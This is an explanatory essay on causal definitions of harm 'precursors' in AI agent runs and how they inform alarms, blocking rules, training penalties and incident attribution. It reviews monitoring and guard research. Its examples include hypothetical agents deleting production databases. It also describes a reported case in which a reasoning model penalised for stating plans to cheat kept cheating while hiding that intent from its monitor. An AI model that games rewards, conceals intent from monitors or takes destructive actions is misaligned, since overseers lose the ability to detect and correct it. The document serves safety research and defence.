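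Exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by chance, but regulation can produce it systematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gene that codes for a protein and also suppresses another gene for the same protein. It notes that Cartwright and Holly Andersen consider such cases widespread. A company may similarly tighten its agent's safeguards on each type of task until all types have the same harm rate. The type of task will then no longer predict harm, however much the underlying dangers differ.

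Influences that nearly cancel are almost as hard to detect. If the clot rates were 2.2% and 2.4%, an experiment would need about 88,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference.

An experimenter can separate the two influences by blocking one path and repeating the comparison. In recorded data, an analyst can compare cases with the same value of the mediator, pregnancy. This is less reliable because pregnancy is also a collider if another factor influences both pregnancy and clots.

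### When the safer option does the damage

After an incident, people usually want to know what caused that particular harm. Philosophers call this single-case or actual causation and distinguish it from general causation, which concerns what tends to happen across many cases. Both definitions of a precursor are general, so they can give the wrong answer about a single run.

Suppose an agent has to free some disk space. It can run its own clean-up script, which deletes the production database 5% of the time, or leave the work to an old nightly process, which deletes it 20% of the time. In one run, the agent uses the script and it deletes the database. Although the script caused the deletion, it is not a precursor under either definition, because choosing it lowers the probability of a deletion from 20% to 5%. The company should want its agent to keep choosing the script.

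Philosophers illustrate the same structure with a story about two people throwing rocks at a bottle. In the Encyclopedia's version, Suzy hits the bottle with half her throws and Billy with 90% of his. Billy plans to throw only if Suzy doesn't, and he follows this plan nine times out of ten. Suzy throws, Billy doesn't, and her rock breaks the bottle, even though her throw lowered the probability of the bottle breaking from 81% to 54.5%.

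Conversely, an action can raise the probability of harm without contributing to it. If Billy and Suzy both throw and only Suzy's rock hits, Billy's throw raised the probability that the bottle would break from 50% to 95% but did not help break it. Similarly, a coding agent might open an administrator credential just before a colleague's faulty script deletes the database. Opening the credential is a precursor under both definitions, but it played no part in this deletion.

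One proposed solution is to hold fixed what actually happened elsewhere. The Encyclopedia presents a simplified version of a definition by Luke Fenton-Glynn that does this. Given that Billy didn't throw, Suzy's throw raised the probability of a broken bottle from 1%, the chance of some other accident, to 50%. Likewise, given that the nightly process didn't run, the script raised the probability of a deletion from zero to 5%.

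The definition also takes into account what happened between the throw and the outcome. Billy's wasted throw does not count as a cause, because a throw followed by a miss does not make a broken bottle more likely. If the model doesn't record whether each rock hit, however, the definition wrongly counts his throw as a cause. This is less of a problem for agents, because their logs usually record the intermediate steps. Even so, the Encyclopedia concludes that no definition of actual causation is widely thought to match people's judgements in every case.

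### What would have happened in one run

Questions of blame often depend on a counterfactual: would the database have survived if the agent had acted differently? Ordinary replays don't quite answer this, because every random event after the change happens afresh. A counterfactual analysis tries to keep the luck that the run actually had. It uses a structural causal model, in which the current state, the action and a hidden random input together determine the next state. The analysis has three steps:

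1. Use the recorded run to infer which values the random inputs probably had.
2. Change the action in question.
3. Recompute the rest of the run with the same random inputs.

Mahale's method of reusing random numbers does this for a simulated agent, where the experimenter knows the inputs. For most real events, the analyst has to infer the inputs, so the result depends on the analyst's model.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that a decision process's transition probabilities do not determine its structural causal model. Different models can predict the same results for every possible experiment but differ on what would have happened in a given run under different actions.

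*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a medical example. Half of the patients with a disease die without treatment. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, so 80% survive. A second drug cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so 80% survive again. A trial that counted only survivors would find no difference between the drugs. But everyone who dies on the first drug would have died without it, while half of those who die on the second would have lived without it.

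The probability that a harm would not have happened without X, given that both occurred, is called the **probability of necessity**. Harm rates alone give only a range for it. In the write-access example, 176 runs with write access end in a deletion, and the same 5,000 runs without write access would produce 88. The simplest explanation is that 88 of the 176 deleted databases would have survived without write access and the other 88 would have been lost anyway, which gives a probability of necessity of 50%. It is also possible that all 176 would have survived and 88 other runs would have ended in a deletion instead, which gives a probability of necessity of 100% with the same harm rates.

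To get a single number, analysts often assume monotonicity. In this example, it means that write access never prevents a deletion, so the answer is 50%. That seems reasonable for write access, but for the clean-up script the same kind of assumption rules out the possibility under investigation. Because the script is safer on average, monotonicity implies that it never deletes a database that the nightly process would have left intact, so this database would have been lost whatever the agent did. Without the assumption, the probability that the database would otherwise have survived could be anything from 0% to 100%. It is 80% if the script and the nightly process fail for unrelated reasons.

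#### Processes with many possible outcomes

Oberst and Sontag extend monotonicity to events with more than two possible outcomes. Under their condition, counterfactual stability, a different outcome could have happened only if changing the action would have multiplied its probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. They satisfy this condition with the Gumbel-max model, which draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution for each possible outcome, adds the logarithm of that outcome's probability, and selects the outcome with the largest sum. The counterfactual is computed with the new probabilities and the same random numbers.

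The result can depend on how the analyst describes the outcomes. If the only outcomes are "deleted" and "not deleted", stability implies monotonicity, and the database in the clean-up example had no chance of surviving. If "deleted by the script" and "deleted by the nightly process" count as separate outcomes, its chance of surviving under the same model is about two in three. The analyst can't tell from the harm rates which description is better, and has to know how the script and the nightly process fail.

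Oberst and Sontag tried the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment. They generated 1,000 patient records under a good treatment policy, hid each patient's glucose level and diabetes status, and learned a new policy from the remaining data. The new policy was worse than the old one, but standard estimates made it look better. The counterfactual estimate was similarly optimistic because it relied on the same incomplete data.

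The advantage of the counterfactual estimate was that the researchers could examine it patient by patient. In about 10% of the records, the patient had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. When the researchers read one of these records alongside the hidden glucose measurements, they found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The counterfactual was wrong about this patient, but it led the researchers to the flaw in the policy. The method seems safest when used to select runs for a person to examine.

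Later work replaces the single answer with a range. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) computes the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities over many possible causal models. In a small example, a transition that normally has a probability of 60% could have a counterfactual probability anywhere between 0% and 100%. Under the Gumbel-max model, it is 65%. Lally and colleagues object to this increase because the observed run could have reached the same state and didn't, which is no reason to think that state more likely. They therefore assume that such outcomes never become more likely in the counterfactual. Together with stability, this assumption narrows the range to exactly 60%. The precision comes entirely from the assumptions, which no experiment can test.

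In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) also account for transition probabilities that are estimated from limited data. They look for the fewest action changes that would have guaranteed a chosen average result, even in the worst case. In one simulated run, an agent moving across a grid ended up in a fire. With one action changed, most counterfactual runs avoided the fire but none reached the goal. With two changed, more than 60% reached it. The number of actions to blame therefore depends on whether the better outcome is taken to be avoiding the fire or reaching the goal.

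The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were necessary. The newer method is more conservative, but it still assumes stability, so it would also rule out the clean-up script as a cause if the analyst recorded only whether the database survived. The main experiments used transition probabilities learned from 100,000 simulated runs, far more than a company will usually have for a rare incident.

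These assumptions are sometimes unnecessary for software. If the nightly process always does the same thing to the same files, the company can restore the files as they were just before the incident, run the process, and see whether the database would have survived. The assumptions matter only for random events that nobody can reproduce, such as a network fault or another person's decision.

### Finding out which case applies

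These checks separate the cases, starting with those that need only recorded runs:

1. Compare the harm rates with and without the state among runs that are unharmed at the same step. Don't discard the state if the rate is lower with it, because write access and the reviewed state would both fail this check.
2. Repeat the comparison within groups that match on what happened before the state. If the gap disappears, the state is probably a symptom, like re-reading the log. If the gap changes sign, the overall figure was an example of Simpson's paradox.
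3. Force the state in some runs and forbid it in others, starting from a random sample of situations. If neither changes the harm rate although a gap remained in the records, look for an unrecorded common cause. Also watch what the agent does when it can't enter the state, since it may reach the same harm by another route, as with the two credentials.
4. If forcing the state doesn't increase harm, list everything that responds to it, including reviewers, automatic checks and the agent's own precautions. Switch these off one at a time in an isolated copy. If harm then rises above the rate without the state, a safeguard was hiding a danger or two effects were cancelling.
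5. For a single incident, follow the log from the state to the harm. If the harm came about through the state, the state may have caused it even if every earlier check was negative, as with the clean-up script. If that route ended before the harm occurred, something else was responsible, even if every earlier check was positive.

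## Choosing a definition for alarms, blocking, training and attribution

The definition a company needs depends on what it will do about the state. In the coding example, re-reading the error log (R) meets only the probability-raising definition of a precursor, while opening the administrator credential (C) meets both definitions. The table shows the results of the company's options over 10,000 tasks. These results hold if halting a run always prevents the deletion and an agent without the administrator credential finds no other way to delete the database.

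| Company's action | Runs affected | Deletions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 480 |
| Halt the run when the agent re-reads the log | 2,400 | 152 |
| Forbid re-reading and let the run continue | 2,400 | 480 |
| Train the agent until it never re-reads the log | 2,400 | 480 |
| Forbid the administrator credential | 1,800 | 0 |
| Forbid the administrator credential only after a re-read log | 880 | 152 |

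Halting a run at an event and banning that event can have opposite results. Halting the run when the log is re-read prevents every later step, including opening the administrator credential, while banning the re-read prevents only the re-read itself.

### Alarms

For an alarm, probability-raising is enough. If the company halts every run in which the agent re-reads the log, it stops 24% of runs, and the only deletions left are those in the other 76%:

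0.76 · 2.0% = 1.5%.

Halting the same number of runs at random would leave a deletion rate of 3.6%, so most of the benefit comes from knowing which runs to halt.

The alarm still depends on the causal claim that stopping a run will prevent the harm without causing another. Sometimes it won't. An agent that stops halfway through a database migration may leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished. A company should therefore test its response to an alarm as carefully as the alarm itself.

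Halting runs when the log is re-read saves about one database for every 7 runs halted. Among runs without a re-read log, it would take 50 halted runs to save one. The alarm is therefore useful if losing a database is between 7 and 50 times as bad as halting a run. If the loss is smaller than that, the company should let every run continue, and if it is larger, the company shouldn't use this agent at all.

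The best argument for requiring a cause even for alarms is that symptoms can stop predicting harm when the system changes. If an update makes the agent re-read the log in every task, an alarm on re-reading will go off in every run and no longer help identify the dangerous ones, although the danger has not changed. An alarm on the administrator credential would still go off before every deletion.

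Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, show how much a detector's performance can drop in new conditions. They train classifiers on a language model's internal activations to recognise unsafe agent runs. With training data from all six of their benchmarks, the best version averages a macro-F1 of 86.2% (the F1 score averaged over the safe and unsafe classes). When they leave the tested benchmark out of the training data, the average falls to 65.7%. On one benchmark, TraceSafe, it falls from 86.5% to 48.3%. The classifier's average is still higher than the 61.1% of the strongest existing guard model.

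These classifiers read complete runs, so their scores measure detection after the fact, not early warning. One of the experiments does include an intervention, on the model's input. Jiao and Anderson compare pairs of runs with identical messages and actions, where one version omits information from the description of the tool the agent calls. Inside the guard models, a single direction in the activations ranks the unsafe run higher in up to 94% of pairs, although the guards' own outputs do no better than chance. When the same edit is made to a tool the agent never calls, the ranking is close to chance. The unsafe tool use therefore causes the activation pattern. An alarm can use this pattern whether or not the pattern itself causes any behaviour.

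### Guards that estimate risk during a run

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, a system first released as Pro2Guard, use probability-raising directly. They describe each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, they estimate how often each combination of facts leads to each other combination, and from this the probability that the run will stay safe. The guard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold. In tests with a simulated household agent, the results were these:

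| Guard's response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and continue | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The risk estimate does add information, but the strictest setting reduces harm mostly by stopping nearly all runs. Without a guard, the unsafe and completed shares add up to 100%. If the guard halted all the runs missing from the other rows, the strictest setting halted about 87%. Halting 87% at random would have left 5.3% of all runs unsafe and 7.7% completed.

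Warning the agent works better than halting it at a threshold of 0.5, on both safety and completed tasks. Wang and colleagues ran the agent with and without the guard, so they have causal evidence that these responses reduce harm. They don't have causal evidence about the states that trigger the responses, but an alarm doesn't require it.

In the driving simulations, the guard provided up to 15.84 seconds of warning at a threshold of 0.3, with no false alarms. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, where the false-alarm rate on safe runs was 100%. The probabilities are also estimated from runs without a guard. Once warnings change the agent's behavior, these estimates describe its old behavior, and the company should collect new runs.

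A guard can also score well just by recognising the type of task. The monitor in Dhodapkar and Pishori's *SafetyDrift* uses separate transition probabilities for each task type. It caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. But research and data-handling tasks accounted for 180 of the 186 violations in their data and only 20 of the 171 safe runs. A rule that flags every run of these two types would catch 96.8% of violations, with false alarms in 11.7% of safe runs. The 72 test runs have nearly the same mix of task types and outcomes, so the rule should score about the same on them as the monitor did. Tracking the agent's state may still improve the timing of the alarm, but these detection figures are no evidence that it improves anything else.

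This study's definition of harm also overlaps with its definition of the warning signs. An agent that has read sensitive data and used the network is in a "critical" state, which becomes "violated" if its actions are also irreversible. An email may count as a violation even if the agent removed the sensitive data first, because the classifier doesn't inspect the text. The levels and the violations are therefore associated partly by definition. A stronger test would measure the harm separately, such as by checking whether any confidential data left the system.

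*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a precursor by timing alone. In its training data, every step within a fixed distance before the first hazardous action is a precursor, with a weight that shrinks as the distance grows. A harmless file listing just before a data leak would count. The trained guard comes closer to measuring probability-raising because it learns the average label for each kind of step, so steps that are just as common in safe runs get a low score.

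The guard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs with long-term risks. In an online test, it achieved a safety rate of 72.9% while preserving 90.4% of task utility. Like the *ProbGuard* results, these support using the score as an alarm but don't show which flagged steps contribute to harm.

### Blocking rules

A blocking rule removes one state and lets the run continue, so the company needs the interventional definition, applied by comparing outcomes with and without that specific rule. Forbidding the agent to re-read the log has no effect, but forbidding the administrator credential affects 18% of runs and prevents every deletion, provided the agent doesn't find another credential. Of the 1,800 affected runs, 1,320 would have ended without a deletion anyway, and some of those tasks may have needed the credential.

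Probability-raising can reduce this disruption by showing when to apply the rule. A re-read log is a symptom of a dangerous run, while use of the administrator credential is a cause of the deletion. If the company forbids the credential only after a re-read log, it affects 880 runs and prevents 328 deletions. Halting runs at the re-read log prevents the same 328 deletions but stops 2,400 runs.

A company may also have to act before it can run an experiment. After a serious incident, it can reasonably block an action that is strongly associated with harm and that the agent rarely needs. It should test the rule soon afterwards, because a useless ban can stay in place for years if harm is rare and nobody expects to see a difference.

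*StepGuard* (2026) distinguishes detecting a source of risk from judging a run unsafe. An agent may read a document containing a planted instruction, recognise it and carry on with its task safely. A rule that blocked every run with a source of risk would also stop these safe runs.

Benchmarks in which harm builds up over several steps seem useful for finding steps to block. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 tasks, each of which divides a harmful objective into steps that look routine. A judge model reads the run up to a given round and decides whether it is harmful. For one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, running in the agent framework Claude Code, the share of runs judged harmful rose from 33.5% in the first round to 48.3% by the fourth. In another framework, IFlow, the share rose from 23.5% to 72.1%. Separate guard models, which saw only the task descriptions, flagged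 fewer than 5% of tasks from the first step and at most 27.0% from the full description.

These figures don't show that any particular step raises the probability of harm or causes it. Every task aims at harm, and the analysis doesn't compare runs with a given step to runs without it. A share that counts harm up to a given round should rise over time even if each step is equally dangerous. The measure also isn't entirely consistent, since the shares for complete runs fall back to 43.0% and 64.2%.

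The benchmark could still support a causal test because its tasks run in isolated environments. An experimenter could replace one step of a task with a harmless one, run both versions and compare how often harm follows. Feng and colleagues already make a similar comparison by running the same model in different frameworks. They report harm in 57.8% of runs in Claude Code, 64.1% in OpenClaw and 74.7% in IFlow. But in their round-by-round analysis, OpenClaw and IFlow have almost the same rate, so only Claude Code's lower rate appears in both analyses.

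### Training against a sign

If the company uses penalties to train the agent to stop re-reading the log, the effect is the same as a ban. Deletions are as frequent as before, and the company can no longer use re-reading as an alarm.

Applying the penalty to the whole run wouldn't help. Among runs where the agent's own credential is in the same condition, those in which the agent opens the administrator credential are no more likely to contain a re-read log than those in which it doesn't. The penalty would therefore give the agent no reason to leave the administrator credential alone.

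Researchers at OpenAI reported a similar problem in 2025. They penalised a reasoning model for writing in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat on programming tasks. With enough training, the model mostly stopped writing about cheating but still often cheated. The penalty had removed the text that a monitor could have used to detect the cheating.

Training calls for the interventional definition, but targeting a real cause doesn't remove the risk. The company can penalise the opening of the administrator credential only when a detector notices it, perhaps from a certain command in the log. The agent may learn to avoid the credential or to open it with a different command. To find out which, the company has to measure the deletions themselves in tasks it didn't use for training. It also makes sense to keep some warning signs out of training so they remain useful for monitoring.

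A symptom can still be useful in training if the company doesn't penalise it. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) addresses the loss of safety that can occur when a model is trained further on new data. It fits a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict whether a response will be harmful before the model writes a word of it. The probe's area under the ROC curve exceeds 0.9, which is good evidence that its score meets the probability-raising definition.

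They then use a risk score s between 0 and 1, which can come from the probe or from a separate judge model, to set the weight of a penalty for departing from the original model:

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s.

The remaining weight, 1 − β, goes to learning the new data. The model stays close to the original when the predicted risk is high and can learn more freely when it is low. The probe doesn't change during this training and reads the original model's activations, so the model in training can't lower its score by altering its own.

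After ordinary training on 300 harmful examples, attacks on five models succeeded 96% to 97% of the time. With the new method, the rate was between 2% and 9%. An existing constrained training method reduced it to between 4% and 14%, so the adaptive weights account for a fairly small part of the improvement over ordinary training. These comparisons are causal evidence that the method as a whole makes attacks less successful. To show that the activations themselves cause harmful responses, an experimenter would have to change them and see whether the responses change.

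### Attribution after an incident

After an incident, the company needs to know what caused the harm in that particular run, and neither definition supplies this. If the coding agent re-read the log, opened the administrator credential and then deleted the database, opening the credential was a cause because the deletion could not have happened without it, while re-reading the log was not, no matter how strongly it predicts deletions.

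General harm rates can still narrow down the answer. The 2,000 tasks with a broken credential produce 400 deletions, and the same tasks with a working one would produce 20. At least 380 of the 400 deletions, or 95%, would not have happened if the company had supplied a working credential. Investigators who stopped at the agent's decision to open the administrator credential would miss the broken credential's role.

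An alarm does not reliably identify the step that caused the harm. Lin and colleagues combine the current risk score with averages over earlier steps so that weak evidence can build up. The guard may therefore sound the alarm several steps after the one that raised the risk. Even without averaging, an alarm may mark only the step where an existing danger became visible, as when the agent re-reads the log because its credential is broken.

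The case for the general definitions is strongest when the company is deciding what to repair. The cause of a single incident may be a coincidence that will never happen again, in which case removing it would prevent little future harm. The company can use the incident to find candidates for repair and choose among them by their effect across all tasks. If it can't restore the system for a replay, general rates may also be the best evidence it has.

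### Screening first, then intervening

A natural way to combine the definitions is to screen many candidate features for probability-raising, then use interventions to test the ones that pass. The main advantage is that this takes fewer replays. An experiment on the administrator credential needs about 113 replays in each of two groups. At that size, testing 200 features would take 45,200 replays, but if only ten pass the screen, testing them would take 2,260. If the second stage uses fresh runs, it also removes features that passed the screen by chance.

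A feature that passes the screen but fails the experiment is still useful for alarms. Re-reading the log, for example, belongs in the alarm system even though banning it would be useless. The company only has to record which tests each feature passed, so that nobody later turns the alarm into a blocking rule.

The procedure's main weakness is that it discards causes that look protective. In the earlier variant of the coding example, write access doubles the risk in every kind of task but is granted mostly in safe ones. It therefore seems to lower the risk overall, and the procedure drops it before the experiment. Screening within groups of similar tasks solves this if the groups capture what makes some tasks riskier than others, which here is the condition of the credential.

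Grouping by task type also removes the inversion in *SafetyDrift*, where "mild" states looked riskier than "critical" ones. Dhodapkar and Pishori report that within each task type, the higher levels had higher risk.

Grouping makes the samples smaller, however. Among tasks with a working credential, the company needs about 2,300 runs with write access and as many without to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% deletion rate from a 1% rate. It also has to know what to group by. If the logs don't show whether the credential was broken, grouping by programming language or customer won't reveal the danger.

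Some further precautions cost little:

- Keep features with a strong association in either direction. This would have saved write access even without the right groups, though it can't help when two effects cancel.
- Test the most powerful permissions, such as deleting data or sending payments, whatever the screen says. There are few of them, and a mistake would be expensive.
- Test a random sample of the rejected features. If several turn out to be causes, the screen is too strict.
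- Force actions that the agent hardly ever takes, if they could do serious damage. The records contain too few cases for any screen to judge them.

With these additions, the two-stage procedure seems the best default for a company with many logs and a limited budget for replays. If the company is considering only a few bans, it can skip the screen and test each ban directly.

### What a claim about a precursor should report

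A reader can't interpret the claim that a state is a precursor without knowing how the researchers tested it. The policy matters even for simple predictions, as Baier and colleagues illustrate with their version of the Suzy and Billy story. Suzy usually hits the bottle when she throws, but if she seldom throws, her throws precede few of the broken bottles. The table lists what a claim should include and gives those details for the administrator credential.

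| Item | What to report | Administrator credential in the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| State or feature | Whether the claim concerns a full state or a condition that many states share, and how much the risk varies among them | A feature; the risk is 40% if the agent's own credential is broken and 10% if it works |
| Step | When the state occurs, and how long afterwards harm still counts | Before any deletion; harm counts until the task ends |
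| Policy | The model version, its instructions, the safeguards and the mix of tasks | The current agent, with a broken credential in 20% of tasks |
| Contrast | What happens instead of the state | The agent decides for itself (4.8% deletions) or can't open the credential (0%) |
| Adjustment | Which earlier factors the analysis holds fixed, and which it could not record | The condition of the agent's own credential; adjusting for it lowers the estimated deletion rate from 26.7% to 16% |
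| Intervention | How the experimenter set the state and from which starting points, or that nobody intervened | The experimenter forces the command that opens the credential, in replays from a random sample of tasks |
| Uncertainty | The number of runs, the confidence interval and the number of other candidates tested | With 18 deletions in 113 forced replays and 5 in 113 others, a difference of 11.5 percentage points (95% interval 3.8 to 19.2); no other candidates tested |
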